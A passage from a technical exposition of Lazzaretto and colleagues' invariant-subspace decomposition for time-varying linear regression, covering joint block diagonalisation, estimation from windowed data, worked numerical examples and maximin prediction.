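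At a single time t, the inputs can always be split into p uncorrelated one-dimensional parts. An eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ_t is a direction v for which Σ_t v = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Σ_t has p perpendicular eigenvectors. The coordinates of the inputs along them are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Principal component analysis uses these axes and usually discards those with small variance. A decorrelating partition keeps all p dimensions, but its parts must be uncorrelated with each other at every time. Two covariance matrices share a full set of eigenvectors only if they commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. If they don't commute, some axes must be grouped into a larger part, within which the correlations may change freely over time.

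A subspace S is uncorrelated with everything perpendicular to it exactly when Σ_t maps every vector in S to a vector in S. Linear algebra textbooks call any such S an invariant subspace of Σ_t. The word "invariant" means something different in "invariant subspace S_inv", since the residual subspace also has this property.

A decorrelating partition breaks the regression into q smaller ones. Let U_j be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span S_j, so that U_jᵀX_t contains the coordinates of the inputs in that part. The linear model implies Cov(X_t, Y_t) = Σ_t γ_t. Since Σ_t does not mix the parts, the same relation holds within each one:

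Cov(U_jᵀX_t, Y_t) = Var(U_jᵀX_t) · U_jᵀγ_t

Multiplying by the inverse of the variance gives

U_jᵀγ_t = Var(U_jᵀX_t)⁻¹ Cov(U_jᵀX_t, Y_t)

The right side is a least-squares regression of the target on part j alone. The left side contains the coordinates of the projection of γ_t onto S_j. Running q separate regressions and adding up the results therefore recovers γ_t exactly. Each projection is also the vector in its subspace that explains the most variance at time t.

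### Joint block diagonalisation

Placing the matrices U_1, …, U_q side by side gives a p-by-p matrix U whose columns are the new axes. The covariance matrix in the new coordinates is UᵀΣ_tU. Its entries are zero wherever the row and the column belong to different parts, so its nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal. These blocks stay in the same positions over time, though the values inside them can change.

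Finding such a U is called joint block diagonalisation. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as finding a decorrelating partition. The columns of U that belong to one block span one part of the partition, and any such partition yields a U with the corresponding blocks. A U with the largest possible number of blocks gives an irreducible partition.

Cai and Liu (2016), in *An Algebraic Approach to Non-Orthogonal General Joint Block Diagonalization*, describe a way to find the blocks when the matrices are known exactly. In the perpendicular case, it starts from the symmetric matrices C that satisfy

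Σ_t C = C Σ_t for every t

These are linear equations in the entries of C. The identity matrix is always a solution, and the other solutions carry the information about the parts. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then C(Σ_t v) = Σ_t(Cv) = λ(Σ_t v), so Σ_t v is either zero or an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue. Each Σ_t therefore maps every eigenspace of C (all the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, together with zero) into itself, and the eigenspaces form a decorrelating partition. A random solution almost surely has the maximum possible number of distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenspaces give an irreducible partition. When the Σ_t are estimated from data, the equations rarely have a useful exact solution, so practical algorithms look for approximate blocks.

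### Sorting the parts

The steps so far use only the inputs, but sorting the parts also uses the target. A part S_j is invariant if the projection Π_j γ_t is the same at every time in the historical record. Lazzaretto and colleagues call such a part opt-invariant, because the vector that explains the most variance within it (the optimum) stays the same. The invariant subspace S_inv is the span of all the opt-invariant parts, and the residual subspace S_res is the span of the rest.

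The partition has to be irreducible for this to work well. In the running example, the whole plane is a valid one-part partition, and γ_t changes on it. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that nothing is stable and miss the stable direction along the second rotated axis.

A part on which the projection is always zero also counts as invariant. Inputs that never help predict the target therefore increase the dimension of S_inv without improving the prediction, so a large S_inv is not necessarily useful.

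Projecting γ_t onto the two subspaces gives

γ_t = β_inv + δ_t

where β_inv lies in S_inv and is constant, while δ_t lies in S_res and contains all the change. The main theorem of Lazzaretto and colleagues expresses both terms as solutions to separate prediction problems:

- β_inv is the vector in S_inv with the highest explained variance, averaged over the historical record.
- δ_t is the vector in S_res with the highest explained variance at time t.

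In the proof, γ_t is the sum of the best vector in S_inv and the best vector in S_res, because the two subspaces are uncorrelated. The best vector in S_inv is the same at every time, so it also maximises the average over time, and the analyst can pool all the data to find it. The analyst has to find the best vector in S_res separately for each time, because it changes.

For times in the historical record, the result follows from how the subspaces were constructed. For later times, it requires the generalisation assumption that S_inv and S_res remain uncorrelated and that the best vector in S_inv stays the same. The smaller parts within each subspace may become correlated with one another. The theorem does not limit how fast or irregularly δ_t changes.

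The invariant component also satisfies the zero-covariance condition. Its prediction error is X_t·δ_t + ε_t, and its prediction is X_t·β_inv. The two are uncorrelated because X_t·δ_t and X_t·β_inv depend on uncorrelated parts of the inputs, and the noise ε_t is unrelated to the inputs.

With known distributions, the full procedure is short:

1. At each time t, compute Σ_t and γ_t = Σ_t⁻¹ Cov(X_t, Y_t).
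2. Find a matrix U that block diagonalises all the Σ_t with as many common blocks as possible.
3. For each block, project γ_t onto the span of its columns. Assign the columns to U_inv if the projection is constant and to U_res if it is not.
4. Regress the target on the coordinates U_invᵀX_t over the whole record and convert the weights back to the original axes, which gives β_inv.
5. At the latest time n, subtract X_n·β_inv from the target and regress the remainder on U_resᵀX_n, which gives δ_n.

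Written out, the regression in step 4 is

β_inv = U_inv (U_invᵀ Σ̄ U_inv)⁻¹ U_invᵀ c̄

where Σ̄ is the average of Σ_t over the record and c̄ is the average of Cov(X_t, Y_t). The regression in step 5 has only as many unknown weights as S_res has dimensions, instead of p.

### The procedure in the running example

The covariance matrix of the two inputs, with its rows separated by a semicolon, is

Σ_t = ¼ · [3σ₁ + σ₂, √3(σ₂ − σ₁); √3(σ₂ − σ₁), σ₁ + 3σ₂]

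where σ₁ and σ₂ are the randomly changing variances of Z₁ and Z₂. When σ₁ = 0.8 and σ₂ = 0.2, the inputs have variances 0.65 and 0.35 and covariance −0.26. When the two values are swapped, the variances swap as well and the covariance becomes +0.26. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ therefore changes sign from time to time, and nothing about the original inputs suggests a fixed structure.

With two inputs, the angle θ of the axes that remove the correlation satisfies

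tan 2θ = 2·Cov(X₁, X₂) / (Var(X₁) − Var(X₂))

The ratio is −0.52/0.30 in one of these cases and 0.52/(−0.30) in the other. Both equal −√3, and the formula for Σ_t shows that the ratio has this value whenever σ₁ and σ₂ differ. The axes are therefore always at θ = −30 degrees, which corresponds to the clockwise rotation

U = [0.5√3, 0.5; −0.5, 0.5√3]

Its columns are the two rotated axes. In the new coordinates, the covariance matrix is

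UᵀΣ_tU = [σ₁, 0; 0, σ₂]

so there are two blocks of size one. The coefficient vector in these coordinates is

Uᵀγ_t = (3 − 2t/n, 2)

The weight 3 − 2t/n on Z₁ changes, so the first column of U spans S_res. The weight on Z₂ does not, so the second column spans S_inv. Returning to the original axes gives

β_inv = 2·(0.5, 0.5√3) = (1, √3)

δ_t = (3 − 2t/n)·(0.5√3, −0.5) = (1.5√3 − √3·t/n, t/n − 1.5)

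Their sum is the γ_t of the example.

### When the split is unique

The matrices Σ_t may allow more than one irreducible partition. Lazzaretto and colleagues show that there is only one if all the eigenvalues of Σ_t are distinct at some time. The eigenvectors of that Σ_t are then unique apart from their signs and lengths. Because Σ_t maps each part into itself, each part must be the span of some of these eigenvectors. Every decorrelating partition is therefore a grouping of the same p axes, and only one such grouping is finest. It puts two axes together if they are correlated at some time or if a chain of such correlations connects them. In the running example, the irreducible partition is unique if σ₁ and σ₂ differ at least once.

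The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two eigenvalues can be equal at each time but belong to different pairs of axes at different times. Cai and Liu give an exact condition, which becomes simple when all parts are perpendicular and one-dimensional. The partition is then ambiguous only if two parts have the same variance at every time, in which case any rotation of the two axes within their plane leaves them uncorrelated.

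Lazzaretto and colleagues construct such a case with three uncorrelated inputs. At some times their variances are 2, 2 and 1, and at all other times they are 3, 3 and 2. The coefficient vector is

γ_t = (1, t, 1)

The three original axes form an irreducible partition. The coefficients on X₁ and X₃ are constant, so S_inv is the plane spanned by these two axes and β_inv = (1, 0, 1).

Because X₁ and X₂ always have equal variances, an analyst could just as well rotate their axes by 45 degrees. The new axes point along (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the third axis stays as it was. The covariance matrices look exactly the same in these coordinates. The projections of γ_t do not:

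| Axis | Projection of γ_t | Constant? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | ((1 − t)/2, (t − 1)/2, 0) | No |
| (1, 1, 0) | ((1 + t)/2, (1 + t)/2, 0) | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Yes |

The coefficient along each rotated axis depends partly on the drifting coefficient on X₂, so S_inv shrinks to the third axis and β_inv becomes (0, 0, 1). When the variances are 2, 2 and 1, this vector explains 1 unit of variance, compared with 3 for (1, 0, 1). Both splits satisfy γ_t = β_inv + δ_t, and the covariance matrices give no basis for choosing between them.

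Only the subspaces are ambiguous. *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) explains that, by the theory of matrix algebras, the finest blocks are unique up to their order and a change of perpendicular axes within each block. In the counterexample, both partitions have two parts with variances 2 and 3 and one with variances 1 and 2.

In their first paper, Lazzaretto and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that every irreducible partition leads to the same S_inv. This assumption is weaker than requiring a unique partition. If the coefficients had been (1, 1, t), rotating the first two axes would have left S_inv unchanged, because the coefficients would have had a constant projection onto every direction in the plane of those axes.

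The bandit paper instead defines S_inv as the largest subspace that meets the conditions, which selects (1, 0, 1) in the counterexample. A subspace qualifies if every Σ_t maps it into itself and it is perpendicular to every change in γ_t. The joint span of any two qualifying subspaces also qualifies, so there is always exactly one largest subspace, the span of them all. So when the distributions are known, an unlucky choice of partition can make S_inv too small but can't add a direction that drifts.

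### How one drifting coefficient can affect a whole block

The analyst sorts whole parts, so a part goes to the residual side even if most of its coefficients are constant. Lazzaretto and colleagues give an example of covariance matrices for which this can matter. Again there are three inputs, and X₃ is uncorrelated with the others and has variance 1. The covariance matrix of X₁ and X₂ takes two values over the record:

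[1, −0.5; −0.5, 1] and [4, −2; −2, 3.5]

These matrices don't commute, so no pair of perpendicular axes in the plane of X₁ and X₂ is uncorrelated at all times. The irreducible partition consists of this plane and the axis of X₃. Suppose the coefficient on X₁ is a drifting number g_t, while the coefficients on X₂ and X₃ are always 1. The projection of γ_t onto the plane is (g_t, 1, 0), which changes, so the whole plane goes to S_res and only X₃ remains on the invariant side.

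Although the coefficient on X₂ never changes, X₂ would be a poor stable predictor by itself. The bias formula gives its best weight when X₁ is left out as 1 − 0.5·g_t for one covariance matrix and about 1 − 0.57·g_t for the other, and both change with g_t. The second LED in the light tunnel probably ended up largely outside the estimated invariant subspace for the same reason.

It follows from the description of the largest S_inv that the residual subspace is the smallest subspace that contains every change in γ_t and that each Σ_t maps into itself. An analyst could build it by starting with the directions in which γ_t changes, multiplying them by each Σ_t, adding any new directions, and repeating until no more appear. In the example, γ_t changes only along X₁. Multiplying (1, 0, 0) by the covariance matrix with the smaller variances gives (1, −0.5, 0), which adds X₂, and the process stops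 there. If the covariance matrices mix all the inputs with one another, this process fills the entire space, and a single drifting coefficient leaves nothing invariant.

This can happen even when the covariances are constant. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs always have variances 1 and 4, and their coefficients are (1 + a_t, 1 − a_t), where a_t drifts. The coefficients change only along (1, −1), and the weight along the perpendicular direction (1, 1) is constant, but the mixtures of the inputs along these two directions are correlated. The only partition into two parts is along the original axes, and both coefficients drift, so S_inv contains only zero. The running example avoids this because its drift lies exactly along one of the uncorrelated axes. This alignment is a substantive assumption. If the direction of drift were unrelated to the covariance structure, it would normally have a component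 along every axis, and no part would be stable.

This example still has a useful time-invariant vector, (1.6, 0.4). Its predictions are uncorrelated with their errors for every a_t, and it always explains 3.2 units of variance. Lazzaretto and colleagues' proof that β_inv is the most predictive time-invariant vector assumes that all time-invariant vectors lie in S_inv, which is not true here. However, (1.6, 0.4) depends on the variances keeping their ratio of 1 to 4. If the variance of X₁ rises to 4 when a_t is −1, the vector's explained variance falls to −4.48.

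### Subspaces that are not perpendicular

Lazzaretto and colleagues also show how to drop the requirement that the parts be perpendicular. The matrix U then only has to be invertible, with columns of length 1 that are perpendicular within each part. As before, UᵀΣ_tU must have the same block structure at every time. Any perpendicular partition still qualifies, so the invariant subspace cannot shrink.

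Dividing γ_t among slanted subspaces requires oblique projections. Unlike an ordinary projection, an oblique projection onto one subspace depends on the other subspaces too. It starts from the only way to write a vector as a sum with one term in each subspace, and returns the term for the subspace in question. With W defined as the transpose of U⁻¹, and U_j and W_j as the columns that belong to part j, the oblique projection of γ_t onto that part is

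U_j W_jᵀ γ_t

When the parts are perpendicular, W equals U and the formula gives the ordinary projection. The analyst again classifies a part as invariant if the projection of γ_t onto it is constant. The formulas for β_inv and δ_t still hold with the new U, and β_inv still satisfies the zero-covariance condition.

In the three-input example with the drifting coefficient g_t, this recovers much of what the perpendicular split gave up. The directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0) are not perpendicular, but the mixture X₁ + 2X₂ is uncorrelated with X₁ for both covariance matrices. The coefficients on the first two inputs split into

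(g_t, 1) = (0.5, 1) + (g_t − 0.5, 0)

so the invariant component is (0.5, 1, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1). Its explained variance is 1.75 for the covariance matrix with the smaller variances and 3.5 for the other, whereas X₃ alone explains 1 unit in both cases.

The split works because a regression of X₂ on X₁ always has slope −0.5. The stable prediction is X₃ plus 0.5·X₁ + X₂, which is the part of X₂ that X₁ cannot predict. X₁ and X₂ are not interchangeable. If the coefficient on X₂ drifts instead and that on X₁ stays at 1, both oblique projections within the plane change, and only X₃ is invariant. A regression of X₁ on X₂ has slope −0.5 at some times and −0.57 at others, so no fixed combination of the two isolates the part of X₁ uncorrelated with X₂.

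The extra freedom makes ambiguity more common. For one-dimensional oblique parts, Cai and Liu's uniqueness condition requires that no two parts have variances whose ratio stays constant over time, whereas perpendicular parts are ambiguous only if their variances are always equal. *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2017) gives a pairwise test of uniqueness for blocks of any size. If no block can be split further, the solution is unique exactly when, for every pair of blocks, the smallest singular value of a certain matrix is positive.

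A constant covariance matrix fails this test because the ratios of the variances never change, which leaves infinitely many oblique partitions. In the example with variances 1 and 4, one such partition consists of the directions (4, 1) and (1, −1). It places all the drift in (1, −1) and gives exactly the invariant component (1.6, 0.4). Choosing the largest invariant subspace would select this partition, but data in which the variances never changed provide no evidence about whether the mixtures would remain uncorrelated if the variances did change.

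## Estimating the split from a finite record

When the distributions are known, the split starts from Σ_t and γ_t at every time. A real record has only one observation per time point, which is not enough to estimate either, so Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate both over stretches of time. Every step of the construction is then approximate, and the analyst has to decide how large a deviation to tolerate.

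### Cutting the record into windows

The analyst first places K windows of length w over the n observations, with w much smaller than n. The windows may overlap. In window k, the sample covariance matrix Σ̂_k serves as the estimate of Σ_t for every t in the window, and an ordinary regression of the target on all p inputs gives the coefficients γ̂_k. In their simulations, Lazzaretto and colleagues use 25 evenly spaced windows of length n/8, so a typical observation falls in about three of them.

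Short windows give noisy estimates. If two inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the typical error in their sample covariance over a window of w observations is 1/√w, which is 0.13 for 62 observations and 0.04 for 750. With ten uncorrelated normal inputs of variance 1 and a noise variance of 0.64, each regression coefficient has a standard error of about 0.11 in the shorter window and 0.03 in the longer one.

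If U block diagonalises every Σ_t, it also block diagonalises their average, so a window that straddles a change still has the right blocks. Each Σ_t also maps S_inv into itself, so apart from sampling error the window's regression coefficients project onto S_inv as β_inv, even if Σ_t and γ_t both change inside the window. However, averaging over a long window shrinks both the differences in variance that distinguish one axis from another and the changes in the coefficients used to detect drift. In the simulations, the covariances change ten times over the record. If those changes are evenly spaced, every window of length n/8 contains at least one.

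### Why the coefficients may jump but the covariances may not

Lazzaretto and colleagues let the drifting coefficients change arbitrarily fast in the historical data, because the analyst never needs δ_t at a particular past time and the projection of γ_t onto S_inv does not depend on δ_t. They do require the covariance matrices to be nearly constant within short windows, because the blocks have to be estimated from these matrices and rapid changes in them can make the blocks hard to detect.

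Suppose two inputs with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.5 at even times and −0.5 at odd times. The average covariance in every window is close to zero, so the inputs appear uncorrelated. Suppose also that the coefficient on the first input, g_t, drifts slowly, while the coefficient on the second is always 1. The best weight for predicting from the second input alone then alternates between 1 + 0.5·g_t and 1 − 0.5·g_t, but a regression over any window gives about 1. The procedure would accept the second input as invariant, although it violates the zero-covariance condition whenever g_t is not zero.

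The running example is also difficult in this respect, because the variances of Z₁ and Z₂ are redrawn at random at each time. The formula for the angle of the axes divides twice the covariance by the difference between the variances. In windows of 40 observations, the true average variances of the two mixtures typically differ by about 0.06. If the inputs are normal, sampling error typically moves twice their estimated covariance by about 0.16. A single window therefore contains almost no information about the angle, and lengthening it does not help, because the difference and the error both shrink in proportion to 1/√w. Estimating the axes requires combining evidence from many windows.

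The procedure can detect drift only if it changes a coefficient's average from one window to another. A coefficient that jumps around a fixed mean at every step looks constant, because all the window regressions estimate roughly that mean.

### Approximate joint diagonalisation

Some algorithms search for approximate blocks directly, but they require the number of blocks in advance. Lazzaretto and colleagues instead use the uwedge algorithm of Tichavský and Yeredor to find a matrix V that makes every VᵀΣ̂_kV as nearly diagonal as possible, then group the columns of V into blocks. They found this a good compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation.

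There are several ways to measure how close the matrices are to diagonal. He and Kressner (2022), in *Randomized Joint Diagonalization of Symmetric Matrices*, describe two common ones. The first is the sum of the squares of all off-diagonal entries. The second applies to positive definite matrices, which include covariance matrices of full rank, and is proportional to

Σ_k [ log det diag(VᵀΣ̂_kV) − log det(VᵀΣ̂_kV) ]

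where diag keeps the diagonal entries and sets the rest to zero. Each term is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, one with the covariances and one without them. For two inputs with correlation r_k in window k, the term is −log(1 − r_k²), which does not depend on their variances. The sum of squares gives more weight to windows in which the inputs vary a lot.

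Most algorithms minimise one of these measures step by step, for example by rotating two axes at a time. According to He and Kressner, no known convergence result guarantees that such a method reaches the best solution. Their own algorithm instead draws a random weight μ_k for each window from a standard normal distribution, forms the matrix Σ_k μ_kΣ̂_k, and computes its eigenvectors with standard software. After several draws, it keeps the eigenvectors that leave the smallest sum of squared off-diagonal entries.

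To see why this works, suppose the covariance matrices are exact and share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue of the combined matrix is then the weighted sum of the variances along one axis. With probability 1, two axes have the same eigenvalue only if their variances are equal in every window, in which case the partition is not unique anyway. He and Kressner also prove that if noisy matrices are within a distance ε of a commuting family, the remaining off-diagonal entries are of order ε with high probability, however close together the eigenvalues are.

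This guarantee limits the off-diagonal entries but doesn't ensure that the axes are right. When two axes have nearly equal variances in every window, any rotation of them leaves small off-diagonal entries, so a wrong pair of directions can satisfy the bound. The result also requires matrices that nearly commute, which in general means that all the true blocks have size one. With larger blocks, the bound for noisy matrices no longer applies, although for exact matrices each eigenvector of the combined matrix still lies within a single block if the eigenvalues are distinct.

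To check this requirement, an analyst can try to diagonalise the matrices Σ̂_j jointly and look at what remains off the diagonal. This is more informative than computing Σ̂_jΣ̂_k − Σ̂_kΣ̂_j for pairs of windows, a difference that He and Kressner caution against relying on. If the difference has size δ, the best general result guarantees only that two commuting matrices exist at a distance of order √δ from the pair, so a difference of 0.01 could correspond to a distance of around 0.1.

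For axes that need not be perpendicular, the method in *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* (He and Kressner, 2024) takes two random combinations of the matrices and solves a generalised eigenvalue problem. He and Kressner prove a similar result for noisy matrices under a mild regularity condition, and stronger results for positive definite ones. They recommend combining the method with an optimisation algorithm. On synthetic data, image separation and recordings of brain activity, the combination was faster than existing optimisation methods and about as accurate. Replacing uwedge with this combination could save time, but these results give no reason to expect a more accurate split.

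### Grouping the axes into blocks

Once V is available, Lazzaretto and colleagues take the largest absolute value of each entry of VᵀΣ̂_kV over all windows. Two axes that are correlated in only one window therefore still get a large entry, which is appropriate because the parts must be uncorrelated at every time. The analyst then chooses a threshold τ, treats all entries below it as zero, and reorders the columns of V so that the remaining entries form blocks along the diagonal. A higher threshold gives more and smaller blocks.

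The threshold minimises

(average absolute entry outside the blocks) + ν · (number of entries inside the blocks) / p²

where the first term is also an average over the windows, and ν is the average of the smallest eigenvalues of the Σ̂_k. Without the second term, a threshold of zero would always be optimal, because a single block leaves no entries outside.

The simulations have ten inputs in blocks of sizes 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 30 of the 100 entries lie inside the blocks. If the entries outside have an average absolute value e because of noise, the correct grouping has a cost of e + 0.3ν. A single block costs ν, so the criterion merges everything if e exceeds 0.7ν. Ten blocks of size one have a penalty of only 0.1ν, but they leave 20 genuine within-block entries outside. If those have an average absolute value a, the total cost is

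(20a + 70e)/90 + 0.1ν

which is lower than the cost of the correct grouping whenever a − e is less than 0.9ν. The criterion can therefore split a block whose internal correlations are real but weak.

Diagonalising first and grouping afterwards may also not find the best blocks. Lazzaretto and colleagues cite an argument by Gutch and Theis (2012) that it does for symmetric matrices. In *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, Cai and Li (2020) write that it is only a conjecture, partially proved, that joint diagonalisation and joint block diagonalisation have the same minima.

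Cai and Li propose an alternative that doesn't need the block sizes in advance. It searches for a matrix X that satisfies Σ_kX = XᵀΣ_k for every k and has only the eigenvalues 1 and −1. The two groups of eigenvectors divide the space into two parts, and the method repeats the search within each part until no further division exists. When the matrices are noisy, it accepts approximate solutions within a chosen tolerance.

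Cai and Li prove that, if the true solution is unique and the noise is small enough, their method finds the right number and sizes of blocks, with an error in the axes proportional to the noise. How much noise the method can tolerate depends on how close the blocks are to splitting further and how close the matrices are to having a second solution. *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* gives an error bound and a condition number, which measures how sensitive the block diagonaliser is to noise.

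The method has not had a realistic test for this purpose. Cai and Li used ten 15-by-15 matrices with hidden blocks of sizes 2, 3, 3 and 4, and repeated each test 20 times. Their method left smaller entries outside the blocks than two optimisation methods that received the block sizes as input, especially at the highest noise level. But even that noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the entries of the hidden blocks. Estimating the covariance of two inputs with variance 1 that precisely would take about 10,000 observations per window.

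### Scoring the blocks and choosing the cut-off

The next step is to decide which blocks have constant coefficients. The analyst averages the γ̂_k over the windows, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and projects the average γ̂ onto each estimated part S_j. The prediction from block j alone is X·Π_jγ̂. In each window, c_jk is the correlation between this prediction and its error, Y − X·Π_jγ̂. Block j goes to the invariant side if

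(1/K) Σ_k |c_jk| ≤ λ

This is the zero-covariance condition with a tolerance. Lazzaretto and colleagues use the correlation instead of the covariance to make scores comparable across data sets. The test relies on the assumption that every time-invariant vector lies in S_inv. When this assumption is doubtful, they suggest checking directly whether the projections Π_jγ̂_k vary between windows.

In the running example, the average weight on the drifting mixture Z₁ is 2. If both mixtures have equal variances and there is no noise, c_jk for Z₁ falls from 0.45 at the start of the record to −0.45 at the end, and its average absolute value is 0.24. For the stable mixture Z₂, the true correlation is always zero, but the expected score is positive because absolute values of random errors do not cancel. It is about 0.8/√w, or 0.10 in windows of 62 observations and 0.03 in windows of 750. A suitable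 λ has to be above this level, so no single value works for records of every length.

Lazzaretto and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. The candidates are zero and the scores of the blocks, so each candidate adds at least one block to the invariant side. They divide the historical record into ten consecutive stretches, leave out one at a time, and estimate β_inv from the other nine. Within the stretch left out, they slide a window of 2p observations forward, refit the residual part on each window, and predict the next target. They choose the smallest λ whose average explained variance is within one standard error of the best.

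Refitting affects which split cross-validation chooses. If cross-validation had used β_inv alone to predict the stretch left out, it would have put both directions of the running example on the invariant side, because with both variances equal to v, the pooled fit explains 8v on average over the historical record and the stable direction only 4v. With refitting, putting a drifting direction on the invariant side increases prediction error because its weight stays fixed at the past average. Putting a stable direction on the residual side also increases the error, because it adds a coefficient to estimate from few observations. With ten normal inputs and a window of 20, estimating all ten coefficients adds about 1.1 times the noise variance to the prediction error, compared with 0.19 times for three.

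The one-standard-error rule favours a small invariant subspace when the evidence is close. This is cautious because a stable direction left out of the invariant subspace can still be refitted, whereas wrongly including a drifting one can cause large errors later. However, all ten stretches come from the historical record, so the chosen λ reflects only the kinds of drift that occurred in it.

### Estimating the invariant component

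The last step computes the estimate β̂_inv with one regression on all the historical data. The regression uses the formula for β_inv from the case of known distributions, with the columns of the accepted blocks as Û_inv and sample covariances in place of the true ones.

The adaptation data could also contribute to this estimate, but Lazzaretto and colleagues leave them out. These data would add little accuracy when n is much larger than m, and the analyst would have to repeat the calculation with every new observation. The analyst estimates the intercept separately, averaging the window regressions' intercepts if they are roughly constant and using the adaptation data to estimate the current intercept if they drift.

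### How the error falls with the length of the record

Lazzaretto and colleagues test the procedure on simulated data with ten inputs, a seven-dimensional invariant subspace and a three-dimensional residual subspace. The inputs are normally distributed, and a random rotation hides the four blocks. The seven invariant coefficients all equal 0.2 before the rotation, and the three drifting ones range from about −0.25 to 1. The noise variance is 0.64. In the historical data, the invariant and drifting parts explain about the same amount of variance. The record has 500, 1,000, 2,500, 4,000 or 6,000 observations, with 20 repetitions for each length.

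The squared distance between β̂_inv and β_inv falls towards zero as n grows. For comparison, setting every coefficient to zero would give a squared error of 7 × 0.2² = 0.28. Leaving out the invariant block of size three would add 0.12 to the squared error, and leaving out the one of size four would add 0.16. Wrongly accepting the drifting block of size one would also add 0.16 if its average coefficient were 0.4.

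The final regression contributes much less error. If the inputs had variance 1 and the subspaces were known, its expected squared error would be about 0.013 with 500 observations and 0.001 with 6,000. Any much larger error has to come from the estimated split. This agrees with Lazzaretto and colleagues, who describe subspace estimation as the main limitation of their method.

They also repeat the simulation with coefficients that change quickly. At each time point, they draw each of the three drifting coefficients at random from an interval of width 1. The centre of the interval changes 20 times over the record, to random values between 0 and 1.2. The error of β̂_inv again falls towards zero, which supports the claim that the drifting coefficients don't have to be smooth. But the moving centres also change the average coefficients between windows, so the simulation does not test the harder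 case of fast jumps around a fixed mean.

### How failures show in the data

When the procedure finds too many blocks, parts of one true block can end up on opposite sides of the split. The estimated invariant and residual coordinates are then correlated, and omitted-variable bias causes the best weights on the invariant side to drift. Computing the correlations between Û_invᵀX and Û_resᵀX in each window can reveal this problem. Values well above 1/√w suggest that the blocks are too small, but this check would miss correlations that cancel within a window, as in the example with alternating signs.

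A drifting direction can be mistaken for an invariant one when its drift is small compared with everything else that affects the target. Suppose a direction has variance 1, its weight differs from the average by 0.1, and the prediction error has variance 1. The correlation is then 0.1, about the same as the score that noise alone produces in windows of 62 observations. With 750 observations per window, the drift would be easy to distinguish from noise. Plotting c_jk against time can also help, because the plot shows the order of the windows, which the score ignores. Slow drift tends to give positive correlations in one part of the record and negative ones in another, a pattern that noise does not show.

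If the variances of two axes are too similar, the estimated axes can point in the wrong directions even when the off-diagonal entries are small. For example, in a single window of 750 observations with two uncorrelated axes, sampling error typically turns the estimated axes by about 3 degrees if the variances are 2 and 1, and by about 19 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1. In the running example, the drifting weight falls by 2 over the record, so a 3-degree error would make the weight along the direction estimated as stable change by 0.1, and a 19-degree error would make it change by 0.65. A warning sign is that repeated runs, from different starting points or random draws, give different axes that fit about equally well.

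A short record makes all these errors more likely. Lazzaretto and colleagues designed both the grouping and the sorting to avoid overestimating, on average, the number of blocks and the size of S_inv. They acknowledge that part of the residual subspace can still end up in the estimate of S_inv when the record is too short, and that the method needs a large n to work well. They also prove a bound on the prediction error, but it assumes that the two subspaces are known, so it does not cover this problem. In her thesis, Lazzaretto likewise says that the bandit version of the method improves performance substantially when enough data are available beforehand.

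## Predicting with the invariant part alone

Without recent labelled observations, a forecaster cannot estimate the current residual component δ_t but must still choose a weight for the residual directions. Predicting with β_inv alone sets that weight to zero, and the pooled fit sets it to the past average. In the running example, the maximin estimator of Meinshausen and Bühlmann falls between the two. The best choice depends on how far the coefficients will move.

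### The worst case over the residual subspace

Suppose the generalisation assumption holds, so the future coefficient vector is β_inv + δ for some δ in S_res, and the forecaster knows nothing else about δ. Theorem 2 of Lazzaretto and colleagues states that β_inv is then the safest choice. At every time t,

β_inv = argmax_β inf_δ [explained variance of β at time t]

where "inf" takes the worst case over all δ in S_res and "argmax" picks the β for which that worst case is best.

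To see why, write any candidate β as b + r, with b in S_inv and r in S_res. Because the two subspaces are uncorrelated, the explained variance splits into two parts:

[2b·Σ_tβ_inv − b·Σ_tb] + [2r·Σ_tδ − r·Σ_tr]

Only the second bracket depends on δ. If r is not zero, setting δ = −c·r for a positive number c makes the bracket −(2c + 1)(r·Σ_tr), which falls without limit as c grows. Any nonzero weight on a residual direction therefore has a worst case of minus infinity. If r is zero, the second bracket is zero, and the first is largest at b = β_inv, where it equals Var(X_t·β_inv).

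When the weight on the drifting part is small, this worst case requires extreme drift. In the running example, suppose a predictor gives the stable mixture Z₂ its correct weight of 2 and the drifting mixture Z₁ a weight of 0.1. If both mixtures have variance 0.5, this predictor does worse than a constant only when the true weight on Z₁ falls below about −20, and that weight was never below 1 in the historical record.

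However, β_inv can be the safest choice even when the drift is limited. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's nearest-point result implies that it has the best worst-case performance whenever some weighted average of the possible values of δ is zero. In the running example, this holds if the weight on Z₁ could lie anywhere between −1.5 and 3. A forecaster who was certain that the weight would stay between 1 and 3 should instead give Z₁ a weight of 1.

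### The maximin estimator

The maximin predictor uses the same criterion, but takes the worst case only over the times in the historical record:

β_mm = argmax_β min_t [explained variance of β at time t]

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the covariance matrix of the inputs stays constant. If both variances in the running example are fixed at 0.5, the past weights on (Z₁, Z₂) form a line segment from (3, 2) to (1, 2). The point on this segment nearest the origin is (1, 2), so the maximin predictor gives Z₁ a weight of 1, which happens to be its weight at the end of the record.

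One could instead minimise the largest error variance. In the running example, this would give Z₁ a weight of 2, halfway between the extremes. If the record also included a brief period in which the weight was 9, the halfway weight would rise to 5, while the maximin weight would stay at 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prefer explained variance for this reason. Extra coefficient values either leave the maximin predictor unchanged or move it closer to zero.

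In practice, the estimator computes the variance that each β explains in each group of observations and chooses the β whose lowest explained variance across groups is highest. This problem is convex, so a numerical search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, propose a simpler calculation that fits a separate regression in each group and changes only how the results are averaged. It uses the weights that give the combined prediction the smallest variance, in line with the nearest-point result.

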